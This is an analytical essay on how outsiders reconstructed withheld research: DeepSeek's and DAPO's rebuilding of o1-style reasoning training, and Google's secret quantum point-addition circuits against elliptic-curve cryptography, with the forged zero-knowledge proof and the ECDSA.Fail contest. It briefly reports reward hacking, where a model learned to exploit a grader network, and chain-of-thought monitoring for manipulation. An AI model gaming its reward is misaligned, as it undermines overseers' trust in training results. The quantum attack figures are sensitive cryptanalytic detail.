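Nobody has announced such tests, and researchers have less reason to ask for them as they move to other methods. Google's own researchers began changing the method the year the Nature paper appeared. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jiang, Songhori and colleagues replaced the program that places the standard cells. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning too little from each trial layout. *EGGPlacer* (2026) calls Google's work pioneering but lists the resources needed for training as a major challenge for such methods, and uses a diffusion model instead, as AlphaFold 3 does.

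## OpenAI's o1 and the rebuilding of reasoning models

Outsiders could not match AlphaChip's results, even though Google published a full paper and most of the code. OpenAI revealed far less about o1, a *reasoning model* (a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers), yet the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several tests about four months later. DeepSeek left details out of its own report, so other teams had to reconstruct its method too, and one of those teams measured how much each of its own fixes helped.

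### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), which describes the general approach. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. In the process, o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first one wasn't working.

Two graphs show o1's accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking about each question. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required several times as much computation. The questions came from the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved an average of 1.8 questions on the 2024 exams, and o1 solved 11.1. When o1 made 1,000 attempts at each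 question and a learned scoring function ranked them, it solved 13.9.

OpenAI did not name the algorithm or describe the training problems. It also hid the raw chains of thought, apart from a few examples, and showed users a summary written by a model. It wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant leaving it unpolished, and it did not want to show it to users in that form. Another reason it gave was "competitive advantage".

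Outsiders therefore had more than an existence proof. They knew which family of methods had worked, and that it kept improving with more computing.

### Search trees and marks for every step

Several of the first attempts to rebuild o1 were more complicated than the method that later succeeded. They relied on *tree search* and *process reward models*. In tree search, a program explores many possible next steps and continues from the promising ones, as a chess program does with moves. A process reward model is a second network that scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer.

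*O1 Replication Journey* (October 2024) combined the two. One model proposed reasoning steps, another scored them, and the researchers pruned the weaker branches from the resulting tree. They turned the tree into long passages of reasoning and trained a model on them. They could score the steps with an open model or with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. They also used PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step grades that OpenAI itself had released.

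By December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* offered a roadmap for reproducing o1. It describes Marco-o1, whose developers used tree search to generate training examples, and o1-coder, whose developers trained a network to write tests so that they could reward programs that passed. The roadmap recommends building a process reward model on top of rewards for final results.

OpenAI's hints fit these guesses. A model that tries "a different approach" might be searching a tree, and the learned scoring function suggested a second network that judges answers. OpenAI had mentioned the scoring function only as a way to choose among finished answers, but a reader could easily suspect that it was also used in training. OpenAI's earlier release of PRM800K suggested the same.

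Some outsiders guessed better. *o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm, and that reinforcement learning makes the model better at searching within its own chain of thought. Noam Brown of OpenAI had given a useful clue in 2024, recalling that the team was still discussing how to get o1 to do such things when it began doing them by itself.

DeepSeek also tried both of the complicated ideas. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it was hard to define a single step of general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the network that graded it. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position can. When DeepSeek limited the branches, the search could get stuck on a mediocre solution. The paper adds that these failures do not prove that either idea is unworkable.

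### DeepSeek's simpler method

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion weights that it had already built. To make its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, it repeated four steps:

1. Give the model a problem that has a checkable answer, and ask it to write its reasoning first.
2. Let it make a group of separate attempts.
3. Check each final answer with a program, which compares the answer to a maths problem with the known one or runs the model's code on tests. A second reward encourages the model to put its reasoning in the right place.
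4. Adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

DeepSeek did not grade the individual steps or give the model examples of good reasoning. It also avoided using a neural network as the judge because the model might learn to exploit its flaws.

The algorithm for the last step is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the attempt's *advantage* is

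*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then changes the weights to increase

*J* = average over the group of min(*ρ*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*ᵢ) − *β* × *D*

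Here *ρ*ᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write attempt *i*, divided by the probability before the update. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so the model gains nothing from a sudden large change. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.

The usual alternative, PPO, needs another network, typically as large as the model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory because the computers hold two sets of weights rather than three.

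During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek made the final model, R1, by first training V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeating the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then retrained V3-Base on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

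The table gives DeepSeek's comparison with two versions of o1. The scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Test | o1, September 2024 | R1-Zero | o1, December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.8 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 77.3 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.4 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 65.9 |

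R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. Its 0.6-point lead on the AIME was less than a tenth of a question. R1 was behind in science and well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where it scored 30.1 against o1's 47.0. DeepSeek took the December figures for o1 from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using o1 from mainland China.

The delay was shorter for the weaker version, o1-preview, which OpenAI had released immediately. OpenAI reported that o1-preview scored 44.6 on the AIME. Alibaba's open model QwQ-32B-Preview, from late 2024, scored 50.0 in DeepSeek's tests. But QwQ scored only 54.5 on GPQA Diamond, against 73.3 for o1-preview, so it matched o1-preview in mathematics but not in reasoning generally.

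It is unclear how much OpenAI's hints helped DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), published in February, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, had introduced GRPO and compared rewards for final answers with rewards for reasoning steps. DeepSeek also had a strong base model. The news of o1 may have helped most by making a long and expensive training run look worthwhile. R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" in the first 4,000 training steps and began using it often only after step 8,000. A team that stopped early would have missed this change, although the steady rise in accuracy would have been a reason to continue even without the news.

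### The settings missing from DeepSeek's report

DeepSeek published R1's weights, but not everything another team needed to repeat the training. The January report gave the formula for GRPO but omitted the values of *ε* and *β*, the learning rate and a breakdown of the training problems.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 17 March 2025) describes the consequences. The team, from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model with about 32 billion weights. DeepSeek had trained the same model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and reported 47% on the AIME. The team's plain GRPO run reached only 30%. Both teams used the same base model, so the difference must have come from the training.

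Yu and colleagues found several faults in their run and added the fixes one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Skip questions that teach nothing | 50 | 8 |

The final version beat DeepSeek's 47% with half as many training steps. Yu and colleagues count four techniques because they treat the first and third changes, which both deal with overlong answers, as one.

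**Overlong answers.** Training has to limit the length of an answer, and the program had been treating any answer that reached the limit as wrong, which penalized sound reasoning for being long. Ignoring these answers added six points. The team then replaced the sudden penalty with a gradual one that began after 16,384 tokens and grew in proportion to the excess, reaching a full point at 20,480.

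The clipping limit, *ε*, is usually 0.2, so an update has no incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.9 can still become almost certain, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The model soon settled on a few familiar phrases and gave nearly identical answers, which left it little to learn from. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28, which added two points to the model's score, and kept the lower one at 0.2 because loosening that too would have let the model eliminate unlikely tokens altogether.

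**The weight of each token.** The plain version averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer, then over the answers. A token in a 10,000-token answer therefore counted a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long solutions, and training barely discouraged long stretches of gibberish. Averaging over all the tokens at once added only one point but made training more stable.

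If all 16 attempts at a question are correct, or all are wrong, each attempt's score equals the group's average. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improved, it answered more questions correctly on every attempt, so each batch contained less useful information. The team therefore kept drawing questions until each batch was full of questions with both correct and incorrect attempts. This required more attempts per step but fewer steps, and had little effect on total training time.

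These gains depend on the order the team added the fixes in. Skipping useless questions gained eight points when the other fixes were already in place, and might have gained a different amount on its own. The team also made two changes that the table does not measure separately. It removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model, since a model learning to reason has to change a lot. It also rewrote its 17,000 problems so that every answer was a whole number, which made the checker more reliable. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new problem gave the form *k* − *m*√*n* and asked for *k* + *m* + *n*, so the new answer was 19.

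Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, and cited seven other papers whose researchers had similar difficulties. Their experiment shows that the published description was not enough for a capable team to match the result on its first serious run, but it does not show that DeepSeek used the fixes they found. DeepSeek's omissions delayed a full public recipe by only about two months, because the team could test each change against a known target and an automatic checker. The team then published its code and data, so the next team did not have to repeat the search.

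### Learning from another model's reasoning

A developer can produce a reasoning model without rebuilding the method by training its own model on the written reasoning of an existing one, which researchers call *distillation*. DeepSeek did this with the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-weight base model. The distilled model scored 72.6% on the AIME, and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%.

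Copying was therefore cheaper than rebuilding and, at this size, much more effective. OpenAI's decision to hide the raw chains of thought looks commercially sensible, because a competitor could see o1's answers and summaries but not the text that would have been most useful for training.

Other companies' models soon provided that text. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 difficult, varied, good-quality questions and paired each with a chain of reasoning. The reasoning came from Google's Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and a later version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead. After training a model on these examples, they controlled how long it thought. They could cut it off early, or add the word "Wait" when it was about to stop, which often made it check its work. With this technique, its AIME score rose from 50%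 to 57%. The paper reports that the model beat o1-preview by up to 27%, which is relative to o1-preview's score of 44.6%.

s1 also produced a graph of accuracy rising with thinking time, like one of the two that OpenAI had published. This looks like a reconstruction of o1, but *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most of the rise came from cutting the model off. A model that normally needs a long answer does badly when somebody stops it early, and its accuracy recovers as the limit is relaxed. The paper found the same pattern in models that had never learned from another model's reasoning. Matching a published graph is thus poor evidence that a team has found the method behind it.

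The same doubt arose about R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 would be partly a copy, and the four months DeepSeek took would be weaker evidence of how quickly someone could rebuild o1 from the announcement.

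DeepSeek told the referees of its later Nature paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from the web, which already contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without such examples. *DAPO* supports this, because its team reached 50% by rewarding correct answers, but does not prove it, because the team's base model may also have learned from AI-written text on the web.

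### What DeepSeek added in Nature

Nature published the peer-reviewed paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, on 17 September 2025, eight months after the first report. Subbarao Kambhampati, another reviewer, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*).

According to the expanded account in *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning used 26,000 problems in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 66,000 general questions for helpfulness. It also reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and that the whole process from the base model to R1 cost about $294,000 at rental prices. The base model had cost about another $6 million, according to Scientific American.

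The new details make it possible to compare DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B with the one in *DAPO*:

| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per question | 16 | 16 |
| Attempts in each round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates in each round | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest answer | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Penalty for drifting | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | None |

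Yu and colleagues had arrived at almost the same arrangement of attempts and updates as DeepSeek. The biggest difference was the limit on answer length, which DeepSeek set 60% higher. Its program therefore probably cut off fewer answers, which could be one reason it did not need the fixes for overlong answers that gained Yu's team nine points. The two teams also found different ways to let the model move away from its starting point.

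DeepSeek's comparison of GRPO with PPO suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered less than it had seemed. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when one setting was left at its default of 0.95, but came close when that setting was raised to 1.0. Specialists in reinforcement learning had long known that such small choices could change a result, but readers of the January report could not tell which ones mattered here.

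DeepSeek still did not publish the training data, but this was a smaller obstacle in September than in January because Yu and colleagues had since released their own problems and code. The official details helped researchers understand and check R1, but they arrived too late to save the first teams much work.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models lagged behind closed ones even after R1's success. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones on its general index of capability. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

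How far open models appear to lag depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

Test scores may also exaggerate how useful a reconstruction is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement at its release. They think newer open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that people pay to have closed models do. By that standard, the delay after o1 was much longer than four months.

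As with GPT-3, these gaps partly reflect differences in computing power and staff, so they do not measure what secrecy achieves.

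## Google's quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography

OpenAI gave the teams that wanted to match o1 two graphs and a list of test scores. Google gave outsiders a much more exact target when it announced its quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography in March 2026. It disclosed the number of qubits and gates in each of its secret circuits. About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits of nearly the same size. He took the most important idea from an earlier paper by Google's team.

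### Why the size of the circuit matters

In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number and a public key is a point on a curve. The owner's computer finds the public key by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times, using shortcuts that make the calculation fast. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work backwards from the public key to the private key in a practical amount of time. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could do it, so the open question is how large and how fast that computer must be.

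The number of logical, or error-corrected, qubits determines how large the machine must be. Physical qubits often go wrong, so each logical qubit requires hundreds of them. Babbush and colleagues assume a fast machine takes about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. The computer can do half of the work before it knows which key to attack, which leaves 9 to 12 minutes once the key is known.

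A Bitcoin payment reveals the sender's public key, and the network takes ten minutes on average to record the payment. A thief who works out the private key in that time could redirect the money. The best earlier design needed 200 million gates, so the second half of its calculation would take about 25 minutes, which is usually too long. A thief with a slower machine could still steal from addresses whose public keys have been visible for years.

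Earlier designs used few qubits or few gates, but not both. One needed only 200 million gates but more than 2,200 logical qubits, and another needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates. Google's circuits need few of either, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run them, about a twentieth of the previous figure. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), 2026 hardware has only about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstration of logical qubits reached 96.

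### What Google disclosed and why it kept the rest

Shor's algorithm uses nearly all of its gates for one operation, adding two points on the curve. Google kept secret a more efficient circuit for this operation. One version uses at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

Babbush and colleagues explain how to get from these figures to the cost of the whole attack. The algorithm works through two 256-bit numbers, 16 bits at a time, which would take 32 point additions. Standard shortcuts remove four of them. Each of the remaining 28 also needs three table lookups, at 2¹⁶ gates each. For the first circuit, the total is

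28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 81 million gates,

and for the second it is about 64 million. The computer also needs 16 more qubits to hold the bits it is working on. Both totals fall within the limits of 90 million and 70 million gates that Google announced.

Google's researchers had previously published such attacks in full, including their circuits for breaking the widely used RSA system. They now argued that a detailed design might help criminals or hostile governments, while defenders needed to know only the computing resources an attack would require. Defenders who overestimate those resources may wait too long to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which resists quantum computers. People who find a software flaw usually give the maker a few months to fix it before publishing the details, but the users of a cryptocurrency may need much longer to agree on a replacement. More than 1.7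 million bitcoins are held in an old type of address with a visible public key, and owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins.

Google also wanted its figures to be verifiable, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence and an unsupported claim about breaking it could do damage even if it was false. Babbush and Neven presented the zero-knowledge proof as a way for anyone to verify the figures "without providing a roadmap for bad actors". They had consulted the US government, and they urged other research teams to withhold their circuits too.

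### A proof that hides the circuit

The proof rests on a test program that Google published. Google ran it privately on each secret circuit, in five steps:

1. The program computes a *hash* of the circuit, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the circuit. Google publishes the hash, so it cannot swap in a different circuit later.
2. The program uses the circuit itself to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs. Google cannot simply pick inputs that suit its circuit, because any change to the circuit changes the tests.
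3. The program simulates the circuit on every input and compares the result with the correct sum. An ordinary computer can do this because point addition needs only a restricted type of quantum circuit.
4. The program counts the qubits and gates and stops if there are more than Google claimed.
5. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that records every step of a calculation, turns the record into a short mathematical proof that the program finished without an error. Anyone can check this proof, but it contains no usable information about the circuit.

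A circuit that gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The proof therefore guarantees only that the circuit is at least 99% accurate, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate a small number of errors.

The proof covers only point addition. Babbush and colleagues considered this sufficient because the rest of the algorithm is well known, but they had to explain how the circuit fits into it. They revealed that they process the bits in groups, that the circuit performs ordinary logic on quantum data, and that it clears its temporary results by measuring them. They also disclosed that the number of qubits grows as about 4.5 times the key length.

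### The forged proof

On 2 April, Simon (2026) asked a post-quantum cryptography mailing list whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack, in a post titled *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof was arguably stronger than traditional peer review for this kind of claim. About two weeks later, researchers at a security company forged such a proof.

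Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for a real circuit of this kind. Keegan Ryan, who led the work, found mistakes in Google's test program rather than breaking the underlying mathematics. One mistake let him disguise Toffoli gates so that the program ran them without counting them. Another let his circuit erase information, which a quantum circuit cannot do in that way. His circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's.

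Google's original checking software accepted the forgery, which nobody could have distinguished from a genuine proof. Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits concluded that the scientific claims were unaffected. But for the first two and a half weeks, the proof could not rule out a false claim, and readers who believed Google were relying on the reputations of its researchers.

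Ryan found the mistakes because Google had published the test program with clear instructions. Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge systems move the need for trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Schrottenloher's circuits later gave a simpler reason to believe Google, since anyone could read them and see how an attack of that size would work.

### How Schrottenloher rebuilt the circuits

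Schrottenloher's paper appeared on 1 June, 62 days after Google's announcement. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives two circuits that closely match Google's pair:

| Version | Google's qubits | Schrottenloher's qubits | Google's Toffoli gates | Schrottenloher's Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 | 1,192 | 2.7 million | 2.39 million |
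| Fewer gates | 1,425 | 1,446 | 2.1 million | 1.86 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits. He reports 6.5% to 10% fewer gates, although the counts in his table imply about 11% fewer for a single point addition. He tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs. To save time, his simulation treated additions and comparisons as single steps instead of simulating every gate. He published the code, along with a version for other curves of the same general type that needs about 50% more gates.

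Most of the design was already public:

| Part of the design | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The overall plan: standard Shor's algorithm, 16 bits at a time, 28 point additions | Google's March paper |
| Permission to fail on rare inputs | Google's March paper and earlier work |
| The sequence of steps in a point addition | Earlier papers by other researchers |
| The method of dividing and multiplying in little space | An October 2025 paper by Google's team |
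| Cheaper arithmetic for the remainders | Schrottenloher |

The space-saving method was the key. To add two points on the curve, a computer has to divide one large number by another modulo a fixed prime. It usually does this with Euclid's algorithm, which shrinks a pair of numbers step by step while building up a second pair that gives the answer. A quantum computer has to be able to reverse every step, so it must also keep a record of the steps. Storing this record and both pairs of numbers takes a lot of qubits.

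In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*, Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025) split the work into two passes. The first pass shrinks one pair of numbers and records only which choice it made at each step. The record can grow into the space freed by the shrinking numbers. The second pass replays the record to build the other pair, so the computer never holds everything at full size. They developed this for Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI), a quantum method for optimisation problems, and used it on polynomials. Schrottenloher adapted it to whole numbers. He then reduced the computation needed for the remaining arithmetic, partly by comparing only the leading digits of large numbers and partly by exploiting the special form of the prime that Bitcoin uses.

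The DQI paper and the March paper share four authors, including Gidney, who had found the more efficient attack. The DQI paper's abstract openly states that its improvements also apply to Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms, the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers, and did not expect it to last the year. He remembers the DQI paper as appearing four months before the March paper, but it is dated 9 October 2025, more than five months before.

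The 62 days are therefore the time it took somebody to connect two papers. Inventing the method might have taken much longer. Gidney doubts the secret would have lasted long even without the leak, but no other case shows how long this idea would have taken to rediscover.

The dates also suggest that the announcement itself helped. The DQI paper was public for 173 days before Google announced its attack, and no outsider published circuits like Google's in that time, even though the abstract pointed to the application. After the announcement, an outsider did so in about a third of that time. One case cannot prove that the announcement helped, since Schrottenloher may already have been working on the problem. But it fits the argument that much of the help comes from knowing that something works and where to look.

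The algorithm more likely stayed secret for two months than for the few days that Bischoff reported in September in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, because Gidney, who knows the algorithm, congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match it.

### ECDSA.Fail

On 30 May 2026, two days before Schrottenloher's paper, the company Eigen Labs opened a public contest to find more efficient circuits for point addition. Gidney calls the contest "a direct consequence" of Google's paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Entrants tried to lower a score, the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. A program checked each entry, and the contest published every accepted improvement so the next entrant could build on it. More than 100 people took part and used AI coding agents for most of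 the work. The contest accepted over 400 improvements in about eight weeks.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting circuit | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 |
| Google's version with fewer gates | 1,425 | 2,100,000 | 2.993 |
| Best entry on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 |
| The same entry, adapted to Google's version of the algorithm | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 1.957 |
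| A later entry | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 |

By 26 July the contestants had cut the starting score by 86%, to half of Google's. Long and colleagues warn against reading this as a strict victory, because the circuits do slightly different jobs. One of the two points is ordinary known data in the contest, but a quantum lookup supplies it in Google's version of the algorithm, which rules out some of the shortcuts. Adapting the best entry to Google's version added 11 qubits and increased the number of gates by about 30%, but its score was still about a third below Google's.

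The entries can also be less accurate than their perfect test results suggest. When Long and colleagues tried the best entry on 100,000 independent inputs, it failed on 0.192% of them. A circuit with that error rate has only about a 1 in 34 million chance of passing all 9,024 official tests. Contestants got around this by adding operations that only changed the circuit's fingerprint, which determines the test inputs, until they found a set with no failures. The errors are still rare enough to be tolerable, since over 28 additions they would spoil roughly one run in twenty. Google's proof guarantees only 99% accuracy, so it doesn't rule out errors of this size either.

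Long and colleagues also stress that they have optimised one part of an attack. They have not assembled and tested the full algorithm or calculated the resources it would need with error correction.

How much the AI agents contributed is harder to establish, because nobody ran the same contest without AI. Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted changes by their main purpose. In 244, the contestants had removed or shortened operations that were rarely or never needed, which is patient work that suits an agent with an automatic checker. Only two changes replaced the underlying algorithm. After 26 July, however, one participant's agents helped combine two known ideas into a new way of dividing, which produced the score of 1.259 billion.

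The agents did not find Google's key idea on their own. Contestants using the older method of division reached about 2,002 qubits. They adopted the record-and-replay method only after Schrottenloher had published it for elliptic curves, and then reached 1,168. This is a weak test of what agents can do, because the contest had been open for only two days and few people had joined, although every agent that could search the literature had access to the DQI paper.

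The same timeline casts doubt on an unconfirmed report that AI agents came within about 80% of Google's result in a weekend. During the contest's first weekend, 30 and 31 May, entrants were still using the older method, which never produced a circuit with fewer than 2,002 qubits, about 40% more than Google's larger circuit. Agents may have come that close on a later weekend, but by then they could start from Schrottenloher's design.

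Other researchers have since built on the contest's circuits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them to split the attack into 102 shorter runs, each needing 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The total work is greater, but the computer has to stay free of errors for much less time. The paper compares this approach with a recent single-run design by Häner and colleagues, which needs 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates. That design has almost the same number of qubits as Google's larger circuit and just over half the gates.

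### What the target and the checker added

Google's figures revealed something about how its circuits worked, as well as how good they were. The curve uses 256-bit numbers, so 1,175 qubits can hold about 4.6 of them. The point being updated takes up two, which leaves room for about 2.6 during the division. Ryan made this calculation in April while building his forgery. He noted that a common way of dividing on a quantum computer needs about 512 extra qubits to record its steps, and that a circuit of Google's size based on that method would have to do without them. Ryan, a security researcher with little experience of quantum programming, had identified the main obstacle within about two weeks, but not how Google got around it.

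Publishing two circuits revealed a little more. They differ by 250 qubits, close to the size of one 256-bit number, which suggests that the faster version uses space for one more number to save gates. Schrottenloher's two versions differ by 254 qubits, and he switched to faster addition circuits when he had more room. If Google had announced only that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits were enough, it would have warned defenders almost as well and given rebuilders much less information, but it would have had no precise claim to prove.

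A team with precise figures also knows when to keep going. Without them, a researcher who had cut the previous best design from more than 2,200 qubits to 1,800 might have published and moved on. Because Schrottenloher had the figures, he could see that he wasn't finished until he was near 1,175 qubits.

Google also supplied the checker, because a zero-knowledge proof of this kind requires a public program that defines exactly what counts as success. Anyone can use that program to grade their own attempts. The contest's organisers adopted Google's method of generating test inputs, including the number of inputs, 9,024.

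The checker probably did little for the first reconstruction, because Schrottenloher used his own software and could have tested point addition without Google's help. It mattered more once contestants had the right method, which came from reading papers. People without specialist training, and their agents, could then make hundreds of small improvements without an expert reviewing each one. The halving of Google's score came mostly from this repeated testing.

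### Gidney's case for open publication

Gidney had agreed to the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise, after colleagues questioned whether he should publish at all. On the day Schrottenloher's paper came out, he concluded: "We should just publish openly." He thinks the benefits of withholding were negligible, and gives four reasons why it doesn't work:

- **Secrets spread.** Circuits for different purposes share the same adders, multipliers and lookups. To hide an improvement in one, a team must also hide it in the others.
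- Announcing a secret draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to help somebody find it.
- A proof identifies the people who know the secret. If large quantum computers already existed, a criminal or government could force them to reveal it.

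The leak through the DQI paper strongly supports the first reason. Google could perhaps have prevented the leak, because Gidney says he found the more efficient attack around June 2025, before the DQI paper came out in October. But Google would have had to withhold a useful technique from an unrelated paper about optimisation, and then from every later paper that used it. Each omission would have slowed harmless research.

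His argument about attention is harder to test. The contest did follow from Google's paper, but Google had also promoted the result in a blog post and addressed it to the whole cryptocurrency industry. An open paper with the same figures would have attracted many readers too, and contestants could have started from Google's circuits instead of a design with a score more than three times as high. The secrecy may have made the problem more appealing, as it did for Leahy with GPT-2, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the result's importance.

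Coercion is a real danger only once someone has a machine that could run the circuits. It is also only a reason not to announce a secret, because a team that kept one without saying so would be just as safe from coercion as a team that published everything.

Google's original case for secrecy depends on time, because withholding a circuit protects people only if it stays secret until someone can build a computer to run it, or until most users have moved to new cryptography. Google's deadline for its own move is 2029, about three years after the announcement. The circuit stayed secret for two months, during which no machine had even a tenth of the logical qubits needed to run it. Gidney thinks there is more than a 10% chance that such a computer will arrive within years, but even if it arrives that soon, a two-month delay at this stage would hardly affect who is ready.

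Jeffrey Burdges had made a similar objection on the mailing list two days after the announcement. He argued that a well-funded attacker can always hire people who will eventually reproduce such a result. His argument is especially persuasive for quantum attacks, because anyone able to build a machine with 500,000 qubits can also afford a few specialists in circuit design. Withholding GPT-2 at least kept it from people with little money or skill, but those people couldn't use a quantum circuit even if they had the details.

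Google had a better case for publishing the figures. Defenders needed to know that the attack now required far fewer computing resources, and Schrottenloher's work confirmed that it did. But they would also have learned this from open publication, which would have spared Google the embarrassment of the forged proof. Trail of Bits adds that a zero-knowledge proof can show people that they need to act, but cannot replace the eventual release of the details, which defenders also use.

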